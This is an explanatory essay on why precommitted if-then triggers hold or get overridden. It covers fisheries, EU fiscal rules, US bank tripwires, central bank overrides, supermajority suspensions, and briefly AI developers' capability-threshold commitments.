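# Why Precommitted Triggers Hold or Get Overridden

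## What a precommitted trigger is and how adherence is measured

A precommitted trigger is a rule, set in advance, that requires a specified action when a measure crosses a threshold. A fisheries agency may promise to cut the catch if a fish stock shrinks below a stated size, or a government may promise to cut spending if its deficit passes a stated share of national income. They make these promises before the measure crosses the threshold, when agreement is easier and the sacrifices are still distant. Once it does, officials follow some triggers and waive, redefine or ignore others.

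Schultz and Nie (2012), in *Decision-Making Triggers, Adaptive Management, and Natural Resources Law and Planning*, summarize a trigger as "if this, then what". They studied US agencies that manage federal land and wildlife, where the parties often distrusted each other. The agencies wanted freedom to adjust their plans as evidence came in, and outside groups wanted some assurance that the agencies would not use that freedom to put off unwelcome decisions. A trigger gave the agencies some of that freedom and the outside groups some of that assurance.

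Five fields have long experience with such rules. In fisheries, managers set a total allowable catch, the yearly limit on how much of a stock boats may take, and many harvest rules require them to lower it when the stock falls below a reference level. In nuclear policy, legislatures and international bodies have promised to sanction or cut off aid to states that test a weapon or break their inspection obligations. In public budgets and monetary policy, deficit limits require governments to reduce excessive deficits, and central banks have tied interest-rate decisions to stated levels of inflation or unemployment. In public health, governments have linked closures and other restrictions to counts of infections or hospital patients. In finance, supervisors must restrict or close a bank whose capital drops below set ratios.

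### The six parts of a trigger

Every trigger has an indicator, a threshold, a determination, a required response, and an exit or override. Some also have enforcement. For example, the council of a town that draws all its water from one reservoir might adopt a drought rule.

The indicator is the quantity the trigger is based on, which here is stored water as a share of the reservoir's capacity. The threshold is the value at which action becomes due. The council sets it at 40 percent, far above the level at which the taps run dry, because water cuts take weeks to make a difference.

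The determination is the official finding that the indicator has or has not crossed the threshold. In the town, the water utility's hydrologist reads the gauge on the first of each month and signs the result. If nobody issues the finding, the reservoir can stand at 38 percent for weeks without triggering any action.

The next part is the required response. The utility must reduce deliveries to farms and households by a fifth within ten days. A trigger can require little action even if its earlier parts are precise. Schultz and Nie report that challengers in a dispute over Columbia River salmon objected that crossing a threshold committed the agencies to little of substance. The challengers argued that a trigger must require more than further meetings.

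Enforcement is the consequence for those who do not act. The town fines users who exceed their ration, and any resident may ask a court to order the utility to make the cuts. The right to sue matters more than the fines because the party most likely to default is the one that made the promise. US courts have disagreed over whether citizens can enforce the protective measures that agencies promise in their formal decisions. The US Army's regulations go further than most. They make such promises binding, and a project cannot start until the measures have funding or the environmental analysis has addressed the lack of funding.

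Finally, the rule must state when the response ends. The town's cuts normally stop when the reservoir is back at 50 percent. An override is any decision not to carry out the required response even though the indicator has crossed the threshold. Some overrides are lawful because the rule contains an escape clause, a provision written in advance that allows suspension under stated conditions. For example, the clause may let the council lift the cuts for thirty days if firefighters need the water. The council can also decline to act without relying on the clause, in which case the rule does not authorize the override.

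Agencies often leave several of these blank. Schultz and Nie advise them to state beforehand what they will monitor and when, where the trigger points lie, when the measures begin, and which activities may continue while officials decide (for example, whether the farms may keep pumping during those ten days). In an earlier report on eight cases, *Decision-making Triggers in Adaptive Management* (2011), Nie and Schultz found that some triggers led to detailed and legally binding actions, while others were vague and only opened a range of possible measures.

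### How a trigger fails to hold

The drought rule can fail in at least six ways:

- The council ignores it. The hydrologist reports 38 percent and nothing happens.
- The council waives it. Members accept the reading and vote to let the farms irrigate until harvest.
- The utility redefines the measure. It starts to count water in a lower basin that its pumps cannot reach, and the reading returns to 43 percent.
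- The council renegotiates the rule with the farmers, and the threshold becomes 30 percent or the cut becomes a twentieth.
- Nobody declares the crossing. The hydrologist calls the reading provisional and orders another survey.
- The trigger fires too late. Everyone does what the rule requires, but by then the remaining water cannot last the summer.

Formal waivers are easy to count because they leave a record. The other failures are harder to see, and redefinition is perhaps the hardest because the rule stays in force on paper. On the Pinedale Anticline, a gas field in Wyoming, the federal Bureau of Land Management must respond if mule deer decline by a set percentage. The bureau measured the decline from 2006, six years after drilling had intensified. According to Schultz and Nie, a conservation group argued in court that the bureau had reset the baseline to exclude the herd's losses from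 2000 to 2006. Starting from a smaller herd makes the measured decline smaller for the same number of surviving deer.

Late firing is different because it can happen without anyone breaking a promise. For example, protection under the US Endangered Species Act begins when the government lists a species, often well after the population has fallen below the level biologists would call viable.

Changing a trigger can also be justified. If silt has filled part of the reservoir, a gauge reading of 40 percent means less water than the council believed, and raising the threshold corrects for this. Lowering it might also be justified if a new pipeline has connected the town to a second source. A justified revision is based on new evidence about the indicator, the harm or the response, and applies to future droughts as well as the present one, whereas an override is motivated by the burden of acting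 now. One rough test is whether the council would have made the same change with the reservoir full. The test is imperfect because people tend to examine a rule closely only when following it becomes hard, so honest corrections also cluster around the time the threshold is crossed.

### Numerical and legal compliance

A count of how often rules hold depends on how it treats lawful exceptions. The European Union's budget rules are an example. Under the Stability and Growth Pact, in force since the late 1990s, member states accept limits on their deficits and debts. The *Compliance Tracker*, a database kept by the secretariat of the European Fiscal Board, an EU advisory body, covers their record from 1998 to 2025. It measures numerical compliance, which is whether the figures stayed within the rules' limits, regardless of any exceptions the law allowed. Legal compliance is what the authorities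 decide after applying those exceptions.

The secretariat scores four rules. Up to 2024 a country complied in these cases:

- Deficit rule: the budget deficit was no more than 3 percent of GDP, or exceeded that by at most 0.5 percent of GDP for a single year.
- Debt rule: public debt was below 60 percent of GDP, or the excess over 60 percent had shrunk by a twentieth a year on average over three years.
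- Structural balance rule: the budget balance, corrected for the economic cycle and one-off items, met the country's medium-term objective or improved by at least 0.5 percent of GDP that year.
- Expenditure rule: government spending, after adjustments for interest, one-off items and new revenue measures, grew no faster than the economy's ten-year average potential, less a margin for countries with a structural deficit still to close.

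For each rule, a country scores 1 for each year it complies and 0 for each year it doesn't. For example, a country passes the deficit and debt rules if its deficit reaches 3.4 percent of GDP for only one year and its debt, near 100 percent of GDP, has been falling by slightly more than two points a year. If its structural balance misses both tests and its spending grows too fast, it scores two out of four for the year. A second measure records each deviation as a percentage of GDP. The secretariat uses actual results, not plans, and also gives hypothetical scores for years before a country joined the EU or before a rule existed.

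Compliance with EU-level rules averaged just over 50 percent across all countries, rules and years from 1998 to 2021. Sweden, Denmark, Estonia, Finland and Ireland scored two-thirds or more, while Portugal, Greece, Italy and France scored one-third or less. In *When and why do countries break their national fiscal rules?*, Reuter (2019) also found compliance of around 50 percent with 51 rules that member states had imposed on themselves.

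These scores do not all measure the same thing. A country gets a 0 on the deficit rule for crossing the threshold, whether or not it later makes the required correction. The debt rule is closer to a complete trigger because it has both a threshold (60 percent) and a required response (a steady reduction). A country above the threshold fails only if it does not make that reduction.

Legal verdicts can differ greatly from numerical scores. The European Commission assessed the 2026 draft budgets of 17 euro-area states and found 12 compliant, including those of Portugal, Greece, Italy and France, which all have poor numerical records. The comparison is loose because the Commission was judging one year's plans by the growth of net expenditure, and it allowed for extra defence spending where a state had an active escape clause. The European Fiscal Board, in *The implementation of national medium-term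 fiscal structural plans* (2026), called the Commission's approach "mechanical" and warned that its labels are hard to interpret without qualifications. Numerical scores have the opposite weakness, since they count a government as breaking the rules even if it borrowed during an emergency under a lawful exception.

Renegotiating a rule can also distort the numerical record of compliance. Since a reform in 2024, the debt rule requires countries with debt above 90 percent of GDP to reduce it by one percentage point a year. The old formula required a reduction of about three points a year for a country with debt at 120 percent. Such a country's compliance score could rise from 0 in 2024 to 1 in 2025 with no change in its conduct.

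### What a compliance score can hide

A high adherence score may mean only that a rule required little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this argument in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, responding to scholars who had concluded that enforcement hardly matters because states mostly keep their treaties. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no increase after rehearsals are cut, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom negotiate ones they expect to break. An adherence score doesn't measure the depth of an agreement, meaning how far it obliges states to depart from what they would have done anyway.

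Their model of a tariff treaty shows why states tend to choose shallow promises. Two states start with tariffs of 100 percent, and as the agreed cut deepens, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut larger than about 37 percent.

The same problem affects the European figures. A country that would have run small deficits without the Pact complies easily, so its good score is not evidence that the Pact restrained it. Countries with average debt above 90 percent of GDP averaged a score of 33 percent, while those below 60 percent averaged 67 percent. Part of that gap is circular, because years of excess borrowing produce high debt, which makes the debt rule harder to meet. Scores also depend on things other than restraint. Compliance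 with the deficit rule rises in good times, governments tend to use up a 0.5 percent tolerance margin, and countries with older budget watchdogs score higher.

A low compliance score can understate a rule's effect, because a rule that governments often break may still influence policy. Reuter (2015), in *National numerical fiscal rules*, studied 23 rules in 11 member states and found that governments met them in only about half of all years. But when a government was in breach, the figure that the rule limited tended to move back towards the limit afterwards. Lehtimäki and Kraemer (2026), in *The EU fiscal framework and national fiscal rules*, found a similar effect for the Pact, using data on 28 countries from 1990 to 2021. In years when the Pact bound a country, its budget balance improved more than it otherwise would have. This estimate deserves some caution because countries that joined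 after 1997 became subject to the Pact on accession, which makes its effect difficult to separate from the other effects of membership. Lehtimäki and Kraemer also cite a review of 30 studies by Heinemann and colleagues, which warned that such estimates can be strongly biased unless researchers allow for why countries have rules.

### Capability triggers

Since 2023 some AI developers have made promises usually called if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky describes the pattern in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. If a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and must delay deployment or development until it does. In the primer's main example, the capability is advising a novice well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer must then ensure that users cannot draw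 out such advice and that terrorists are very unlikely to steal the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats these commitments as a key part of developers' safety frameworks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 12 published policies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Companies often determine whether a model has reached a threshold out of public view, using internal tests that outsiders cannot easily check.

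### Four explanations

Researchers disagree about why some triggers hold and others are overridden, but the reservoir example can illustrate each of the main explanations. The most familiar is weak binding, where the council overrides the rule because no court, penalty or public outcry deters it. A second is excess rigidity. The rule makes no exception for a week when heavy rain is expected, so the council sets it aside altogether, and does so more readily the next time. A third is a bad measure, such as a gauge that lags behind the drought or that the utility can adjust. The last is that the burden falls on powerful people, as when the cuts hit the largest farms and their owners have influence over the council.

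More than one of these explanations can be true of the same town, but they predict different things. A stricter law should make the trigger hold more often if the problem is that the trigger isn't binding enough, and less often if the problem is that it's too rigid. A better gauge should help little if the main obstacle is who loses the water.

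## The case for binding tightly

The idea that triggers fail because they bind too weakly is grounded in economics. Economists have shown that even well-informed officials who want only the public good will break promises they were right to make.

### Time inconsistency

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a problem that economists call time inconsistency, in which the plan that is best beforehand is no longer the planner's best choice when the time to act comes. One of its examples is a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, levees are worth their cost. A government can announce that it will never build levees, but people who see that it will build them anyway move in, and the army's engineers then build the levees. The public ends up paying to protect houses that it would have been better not to build.

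Their general argument requires only two periods. People make a decision in the first, and officials choose a policy in the second. Since the decision has already been made, the officials take it as given and pick whatever policy works best. But people considered the policy they expected when they made that decision, and the officials ignore this influence. The omission is harmless only if the expected policy did not affect what people did, or if what they did does not affect public welfare.

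Kydland and Prescott applied this to inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. A central bank that tries to exploit this each year ends up with high inflation but no lower unemployment, because everyone expects the inflation.

This result requires neither short-sighted officials nor a conflict of interest. The officials in the model weigh the whole future. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that complaints about a greedy despot or a divided society are easy to understand, but that Kydland and Prescott found the problem even where all households are identical.

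Suppose a bank supervisor promises to close any bank that fails, and a bank's owners can choose safe or risky loans. If the bank fails and the supervisor closes it, the owners lose their $30 million stake. If the supervisor rescues it, they keep the stake but make no profit that year. The figures are invented, in millions of dollars a year, and the failure rates are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple.

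| | Safe lending | Risky lending |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the bank fails | 10% | 40% |
| Owners' profit if it survives | 10 | 20 |
| Owners' average gain if they expect closure | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 | 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 30 = 0 |
| Owners' average gain if they expect rescue | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.6 × 20 = 12 |

Owners who believe the promise lend safely, and owners who expect a rescue make risky loans. Suppose that closing a failing bank costs the public 60, because the insurer must pay depositors and local firms lose their lender, while a rescue costs 40. Once a bank is failing, the supervisor saves 20 by breaking the promise. The owners can foresee this, so they make risky loans, and the public pays 0.4 × 40 = 16 a year on average. If the supervisor had no way to break the promise, the owners would lend safely and the public would pay 0.1 × 60 = 6. Convincing the owners and then rescuing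 the bank anyway would cost the least, at 0.1 × 40 = 4, but it works only if the owners don't expect the rescue.

*Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation* (Chari and Kehoe, 2013) reaches a similar conclusion about firms in general. In the model, costly bankruptcy gives managers a reason to perform well. A government that could commit would leave private contracts alone, but one that cannot has an incentive to buy the debt of distressed firms and renegotiate their managers' contracts.

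The temptation also grows with the number of failures. When few banks fail, the surviving banks can buy them. *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) shows that when many fail together, a rescue becomes the better choice for the supervisor. Banks therefore have a reason to herd into the same investments, which makes them more likely to fail together.

### The compliance condition

A party will carry out a costly response only if escaping it would cost at least as much. In symbols, it complies only if

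C ≤ P + B

where C is the extra cost of the required response compared with the best alternative at that moment, P is the penalty for breach, and B is the future value of being believed, which a breach would destroy. All three are costs as the deciding party sees them, which may differ from the costs to everyone else.

In the bank example, C is 60 − 40 = 20. As long as owners believe the supervisor, the public saves 16 − 6 = 10 in each later year. If the supervisor gives each year 0.9 times the weight of the year before, those savings are worth 90, which is more than C, so the supervisor will close the bank even without a penalty. An official who expects to leave soon might use a weight of 0.5. The savings are then worth only 10, so this official will close the bank only if the penalty is at least 10.

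Credibility is a weak restraint if people forget quickly. If owners trust the supervisor again two years after a rescue, even the patient supervisor loses only 9 + 8.1 = 17.1 by breaking the promise, less than the 20 it saves. A crisis can also make breaking the promise worthwhile, by raising the amount saved. If many banks fail together and closing each one costs 160, C rises to 120, which exceeds even the full loss of 90. A promise can therefore hold through many small failures and then break in the first large one, even though the rule and the penalty are the same.

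### A single limit and the heaviest penalty

A larger penalty seems the obvious remedy, but it could also deter a government from spending in a real emergency. Halac and Yared (2022), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement*, studied how to balance these concerns in a budget rule. In their model, society sets the rule first. A shock such as a recession then changes the value of public spending, and the government decides how much to borrow. Society and the government judge the result differently:

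- Society's welfare: θU(b) + δ(V(b) − P)
- The government's welfare: θU(b) + βδ(V(b) − P)

Here b is borrowing, U(b) is the benefit of current spending, and θ is the size of the shock that makes this spending more or less valuable. V(b) is welfare in later years, given the debt, P is any penalty, and δ is the normal weight on the future. The government's weight on the future differs from society's by a factor of β, a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.7, the government gives the future 30 percent less weight than society does. Politicians may have this bias because they value spending most while they are in office and can direct it.

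If society could observe how great the government's need is (θ), it could set how much the government may borrow in each situation. If the government had no bias, society could leave the decision to it. But only the government observes θ, and a biased government would always have a reason to exaggerate it, so any rule must give up some discipline or some flexibility.

Society also cannot physically prevent the borrowing. It can only impose penalties, which have a maximum size and harm society as well as the government. For example, Halac and Yared cite an estimate that EU countries that breach their fiscal limits pay 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points more interest on their debt than countries that comply, a cost that taxpayers bear.

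The government's choice is a version of the compliance condition. Let b* be the limit and b′ the amount the government would borrow if it accepted the penalty. It respects the limit only if

θ[U(b′) − U(b*)] ≤ βδ[P + V(b*) − V(b′)].

The left side is what the government gives up now by staying within the limit, and it rises with θ, so breaches happen in bad times. The right side is the penalty plus the future harm from the extra debt. Both are multiplied by β, so the bias that makes a rule necessary also weakens the penalty for breaking it.

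It might seem best to use graded penalties, with a small one for a small excess. Halac and Yared prove that in their model the best rule uses either no penalty or the largest one available. Under a graded scale, many governments would pay moderate penalties, and society would share the cost each time. A penalty that deters a breach costs nothing because nobody has to impose it, and the largest penalty deters the widest range of governments. For many common distributions of shocks, the best rule is then a single borrowing limit with the maximum penalty for any breach. Governments respond to it in one of three ways:

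- After a small shock, the government borrows what it wants, which is less than the limit.
- After a larger shock, it would like to borrow more but stops at the limit.
- After a very large shock, it breaks the limit, accepts the maximum penalty and borrows as much as it then wants.

Society could avoid breaches by loosening the limit until even the worst-hit government would respect it. Whether it should depends on how severe the penalties are and how common large shocks are. With severe penalties, a fairly tight limit will hold in every case, but with weak ones the limit would have to be very loose. Suppose a shock large enough to cause a breach comes once in fifty years. Loosening the limit to accommodate it would allow overborrowing in the other forty-nine, so a tight limit that the government occasionally breaks is better. If such shocks are common, the looser limit is better because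 society would have to impose the penalty too often under a tight one.

A well-designed rule can therefore still be breached sometimes. This partly defends the European budget rules, but compliance of only about 50 percent suggests weak penalties as well as bad luck. In the model, a heavier maximum penalty lets society set a tighter limit and makes breaches rarer. Countries with weak enforcement should set looser limits and will still see more breaches.

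The argument for all-or-nothing penalties depends on penalties harming society as well as the government. Halac and Yared note that graded penalties could produce the ideal result if they hurt only the government and a broad enough range were available. A fine on a private company may be closer to that case, since the public keeps the money.

### Bank tripwires before 1991

The compliance condition suggests three design rules for triggers that hold. The response should be automatic, so that no official has the chance to weigh C against P + B. An outside judge should decide whether the indicator has crossed the threshold, because an official who would bear the cost can otherwise report that it has not. The penalty for breach should be heavy. American banking reformers proposed much of this in the years before 1991, under the name "tripwires".

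They were responding to a wave of failures. Between 1980 and 1989, 1,085 US banks failed or received assistance, according to *Deposit Insurance* (1991), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office). Savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans, were in even worse condition.

In *Deposit insurance reform in the FDIC Improvement Act*, Benston and Kaufman (1998) blame the supervisors as well as the lenders. Before deposit insurance, frightened depositors would withdraw their money and force a weak bank to close, at least temporarily. Insured depositors had little reason to withdraw, so supervisors had to decide when to close a weak bank. In the early 1980s, the supervisors of savings associations cut the capital requirement from 6 to 3 percent of assets and adopted accounting rules that let associations defer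 losses. Capital is the amount by which an institution's assets exceed its debts, and it absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to.

Regulators delayed closing insolvent savings associations because their own insurance fund was insolvent, closures would have exposed the need for taxpayers' money, and they hoped that falling interest rates would restore the associations' health. Rates did fall, and many insolvent associations recovered, but most of those that attracted no new private capital did not survive. Benston and Kaufman put the eventual cost to taxpayers of the decade's bank and savings association failures at almost 3 percent of GDP.

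GAO found similar forbearance among the supervisors of commercial banks. *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 banks that had trouble meeting capital standards at the start of 1988. Supervisors could have taken stronger action against 38 of them, and GAO concluded that they should have in 37 cases. The most common reason for holding back was that the bank had recently received new capital or expected to. Supervisors gave this reason for 14 banks, 11 of which failed to improve their capital. Formal enforcement actions nationwide fell from 814 in 1986 to 411 in 1989, as supervisors came to prefer cooperating with bank managers.

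Banks that faced stronger action tended to have better results. Of the 22 banks that restored their capital and corrected the underlying problem, 15 had faced the strongest action available. Of the 20 that did neither, 14 had faced weaker action than supervisors could have taken. This evidence is only suggestive, because supervisors chose which banks to treat firmly, and those banks may have differed from the rest in other ways. When GAO looked only at whether banks corrected the underlying problem, the relationship was not statistically significant.

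Benston and Kaufman had published their own plan in 1988. It tied the supervisor's duties to a bank's capital as a share of its assets, with these illustrative thresholds:

- At 10 percent or more, the bank faces only light supervision.
- Between 6 and 10 percent, supervisors may restrict its growth, stop its dividends and require a plan to raise capital.
- Between 3 and 6 percent, supervisors must suspend dividends and impose other, harsher restrictions.
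- Below 3 percent, supervisors must quickly sell, merge or liquidate the bank.

The last step comes while the bank still has some capital. Its assets should then cover its deposits, so closing it costs the insurer little or nothing. In the compliance condition, the plan reduces C instead of relying entirely on a large P. Benston and Kaufman also thought that supervisors were more likely to impose gradually increasing sanctions than a single severe one. This is consistent with Halac and Yared, because their maximum penalty punishes a government for breaking its rule, while the graduated sanctions are the required response, which the supervisor has to be willing to carry out.

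GAO's version was less strict. It would have required increasingly forceful action as a bank's condition worsened, with thresholds for earnings, assets and management as well as capital, but supervisors could still waive an action if they justified and documented the decision and got approval. The three federal bank supervisors objected even to this, arguing that they needed discretion to consider each bank's circumstances and that management quality was hard to quantify. Congress included a tripwire system in the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act at the end of 1991, but banks then recovered so quickly that the triggers had no serious early test.

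### The power to unbind

An obvious objection is that whoever can impose a binding rule can also repeal it. A legislature that orders supervisors to close weak banks can repeal the order when the banks are failing, and it will face the same temptation the supervisors did. Halac and Yared (2022) leave this problem aside by assuming that society can commit itself to the penalties in advance.

Officials can also weaken triggers less visibly, by setting the thresholds low. In the 1991 act, Congress specified only one capital threshold, a minimum of 2 percent for the category in the worst condition, and let the supervisors, whom the reformers wanted to bind, choose the others. Benston and Kaufman report that the supervisors set them so low that almost all banks counted as at least adequately capitalized, even before the industry had fully recovered.

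Defenders of binding rules can reply that a rule can work without being unbreakable, as long as escaping it is less attractive than complying when the response is due. A supervisor can decline to act without telling anyone, whereas a legislature has to find a majority and repeal a law in public. It also helps if a repeal takes effect only after, say, two years, because it then cannot save a bank that is failing this month, and legislators will find it harder to know whom they are helping. A legislature might abolish the delay as well, but each additional step makes escape harder.

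Rules can also survive without an outside enforcer. In an earlier version of their paper, Halac and Yared (2019) model a series of governments in which only successors' choices can punish a government. If one government breaks the deficit limit, its successors overspend for a time and then return to the limit. The prospect of that overspending deters the first breach because even a biased government cares somewhat about the future. But this works only if governments are patient enough, and the punishment can't be harsher than later governments are willing to carry out, even if the law prescribes a harsher one.

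Halac and Yared see an example of temporary punishment in Chile, where the government broke its fiscal rule in 2009 and the next administration continued to ignore it. But the same events could also describe a rule that had collapsed, and an observer can't easily tell which has happened while the overspending lasts.

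## The case for leaving room to depart

The opposing view is that many triggers break because they bind too tightly. Rule writers cannot list every situation a rule will meet, and sooner or later it will require something that almost nobody wants. Blanchard, Leandro and Zettelmeyer (2020) make this argument about Europe's budget limits in *Redesigning EU fiscal rules*. They believe economists could not write a good rule in advance, however complex, because nobody can identify all the relevant events, let alone their probabilities. The European limits were too strict in recessions, when they could force a country to cut its deficit, and too loose in the boom of the 2000s, when they did little to contain spending.

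If a rule has no exit, officials who face an unforeseen event must either follow the rule or break it. Breaking it weakens trust in the rule for ordinary times, because outsiders can't easily tell whether the officials had a good reason or just wanted to avoid the burden of complying. A planned exit makes it easier for outsiders to judge which was true. In the drought example, the council could use its firefighting clause during a wildfire, and farmers would still expect cuts in the next ordinary drought. In the compliance condition, the exit protects B, the future value of being believed, when C is exceptionally high.

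Heavy penalties can also discourage officials from making promises. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, describe the penalty for reneging as a key reason policymakers avoid strong commitments on exchange rates. Officials may therefore adopt no trigger at all if they cannot have one with an exit.

### An override at a known cost

The economist Susanne Lohmann published an influential model of such an exit in 1992. A government appoints a "conservative" central banker, who cares more about inflation than society does, and leaves the banker alone in normal times. This lowers the inflation that time inconsistency causes, but a conservative banker also does too little to help in a slump. The government therefore keeps the power to override the banker at a cost to itself, which should be high enough that an override is worthwhile only after a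 large shock. Mihov and Sibert (2002) explain in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees* that Lohmann showed this arrangement works better, if the government can choose both the banker and the cost, than giving full independence either to a conservative or to someone who shares society's preferences.

A simplified example shows why the size of the cost matters. It measures society's loss in a year with a formula from Mihov and Sibert's own model, with one weight set to 1:

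Loss = π²/2 − s(π − x)

π is inflation and x is the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages. The shock, s, determines how much society gains from each point of unexpected inflation. The central bank always chooses zero inflation. A government that overrides it takes x as given and sets inflation equal to s, which reduces the loss by s²/2. The government therefore overrides the bank whenever s²/2 exceeds the penalty for doing so.

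In this invented example, s is 2 in an ordinary year (80 percent of years), 4 in a recession (15 percent) and 10 in a crisis (5 percent). An override is then worth 2, 8 or 50 to the government. The last column of the table counts the cost of overriding as a loss to society too.

| Cost of overriding | When the government overrides | Average inflation | Society's average yearly gain over an unbreakable rule |
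|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every year | 2.7% | −2.99 |
| 5 | Recessions and crises | 1.1% | −0.27 |
| 10 | Crises only | 0.5% | +0.65 |
| 20 | Crises only | 0.5% | +0.15 |
| 60 | Never | 0% | 0 |

At a cost of 5, the government inflates in recessions as well as crises. People come to expect more inflation every year, and this harm, together with the cost of the overrides, outweighs the relief. At a cost of 10, the government inflates only in crises, and society does better than under an unbreakable rule. Raising the cost to 20 adds to the loss from each override without preventing any more of them.

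The power to override the banker can change policy even if the government never uses it. In Lohmann's model, the banker foresees an override and responds to extreme shocks to prevent it. In the example, where an override carries a loss of 10, the banker could prevent one in a crisis by allowing inflation of about 5.5 percent. Moving from there to 10 percent would gain the government no more than it would lose by overriding. Society's average gain would rise to about 1.25, because inflation would be lower and nobody would bear the loss from an override.

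### Asking the citizens

In Lohmann's model, the government decides when to depart from the rule. Another option is to give that decision to the people the rule protects. Coate and Milton (2019), in *Optimal fiscal limits with overrides*, study a tax limit that a constitution's designer must set before anyone knows exactly how much tax citizens will want. A politician who favours higher taxes can exceed the limit only with the citizens' approval.

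An earlier paper, *Optimal Fiscal Limits* (Coate, 2014), compares a spending limit to an incomplete contract. Citizens' wishes depend on too many things to fit into a formula, so the limit comes with a procedure for renegotiating it. About thirty US states limit their own taxes or spending, and all such limits can be overridden, usually by a supermajority of legislators or a referendum.

A vote gives citizens less protection than it seems to, because the politician decides what to propose. Suppose a town limits public spending to 20 percent of its income, and after a flood the citizens would like 24 percent. They would accept anything up to 28 percent, because 28 is no further from 24 than the current 20 is. A politician who wants 30 percent will propose 28, and the citizens will end up no better off than if they had refused. If the rule also caps overrides at 25 percent, the politician will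 propose 25, which is close to what the citizens want. Coate and Milton find that limiting the politician's proposals can make citizens better off, and this is one way it can happen.

The cap can also do harm. A worse flood might lead the citizens to want spending of 34 percent and the politician to want 40. Without a cap, the politician would propose 40 percent, six points more than the citizens want. The cap would hold spending to 25 percent, nine points below what they want.

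How long an override lasts also matters. Coate notes that in some places, when a tax limit is overridden, the higher rate becomes the new limit. In others, the old limit returns the next year, or politicians must propose how long the higher rate will last. If the higher rate becomes the new limit, one emergency can loosen the rule permanently.

### How many votes a suspension should need

Legislatures can often suspend budget rules by a simple majority. *Optimal Supermajority Threshold for Suspending Fiscal Rules* (Arawatari and Ono, 2026) asks whether suspension should require more votes. In the paper's model, two parties favour different kinds of public spending. A governing party that may lose power borrows too much, because it would rather spend on its own priorities now than leave the money to its rival. A spending limit restrains the party, but it can suspend the limit if its share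 of seats is large enough.

Arawatari and Ono prove that the best combination of spending limit and required majority sets the majority somewhere between half the seats and all of them. With a simple majority, every government could ignore the limit. If suspension were impossible, even a government with overwhelming support would have to obey it. For a given spending limit, the best required majority is

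δ = G / (G + L)

where G is what each opposition supporter gains if the limit stays in force, and L is what each government supporter loses. If G is 3 and L is 2, the required majority is 60 percent. At that level the limit costs 60 percent of voters 2 each and benefits the other 40 percent by 3 each, so the totals are equal. If the government has more support than that, suspending the limit does more good than harm. When L is at least as large as G, a simple majority is enough.

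A looser spending limit calls for a larger majority. If the limit is only slightly below what the governing party would choose to spend, it barely hurts that party's supporters, while opposition supporters still benefit. The level of public debt does not affect the best majority, because it changes G and L in the same proportion. Arawatari and Ono therefore suggest adjusting the spending limit as debt changes but fixing the required majority in the constitution. In their numerical example, the best majority falls as the parties' priorities move further apart.

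These results depend on treating suspension as a way for a popular government to carry out its mandate. The model gives a government's supporters more weight the more of them there are, and it does not include pandemics or financial crises. A government with 65 percent of the seats could suspend the limit in a calm year, which Lohmann's override is meant to discourage.

In *Fiscal Rules as Bargaining Chips*, Piguillem and Riboni (2020) model a government that can exceed a spending limit only if the opposition agrees. The opposition can ask for spending on its own priorities in return. This bargaining reduces debt even though the parties keep overriding the limit. It also spreads spending more evenly between their priorities, so negotiable limits serve the public better than unbreakable ones. When the parties' priorities are far apart, a harsh limit works best because it strengthens the opposition's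 bargaining position. Arawatari and Ono find that the best spending limit becomes looser in that situation, but their model allows a large enough party to act alone.

### Standards instead of numbers

Blanchard and colleagues would abandon numerical budget rules. They borrow legal scholars' distinction between rules, whose content is fixed in advance, and standards, which a judge interprets after the event. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at "excessive speed" is a standard.

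Their case for standards begins with how much debt a country can carry. If interest rates exceed growth and both are constant, the highest sustainable debt is

b* = s̄(1 + g) / (r − g)

where r is the interest rate on the debt and g is the growth rate of the economy. The largest budget surplus before interest that the government can maintain is s̄, and both it and the debt are shares of GDP. If s̄ is 3 percent and (r − g)/(1 + g) is also 3 percent, the country can sustain debt of 100 percent of GDP. If that second figure falls to 1 percent, the answer is 300 percent. Interest rates, growth and the political capacity to run surpluses all differ between countries and change over time, so a fixed limit of 60 percent will often be wrong.

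Blanchard and colleagues would instead require debt to remain sustainable "with high probability". The European Commission would simulate many possible paths for a country's debt and estimate the chance that its budget balance is too weak to stabilize it. If that chance were above, say, 5 percent, the country would have to reduce its deficit, at a speed that depended on the risk and the state of the economy. The method still contains a threshold, but analysts can include new information in the estimate without rewriting the law.

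This flexibility makes the choice of judge more important. The EU's treaty leaves decisions on excessive deficits to the Council, where the member governments sit, and its negotiators intended this political judgment to soften the numerical limits. A flexible standard with a lenient judge might not restrain governments at all. Blanchard and colleagues would therefore prefer an independent body, such as the European Court of Justice, and would let the enforcement process stop a budget from becoming law. Their case for flexibility depends on an outside judge, which is also one of the main demands of those who favour tight binding. Since 1994, New Zealand has relied on public reporting and parliamentary scrutiny to enforce standards such as "prudent" debt. Blanchard and colleagues doubt this would be enough in the EU, because national parliaments have little reason to worry about the harm their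 borrowing does to other countries.

Central bankers use the term "constrained discretion" for a similar compromise. A bank publicly commits to an inflation target but uses its own judgment about how to respond to each shock. For example, Mihov and Sibert report that New Zealand's central bank could accept the first effect of a crisis on prices.

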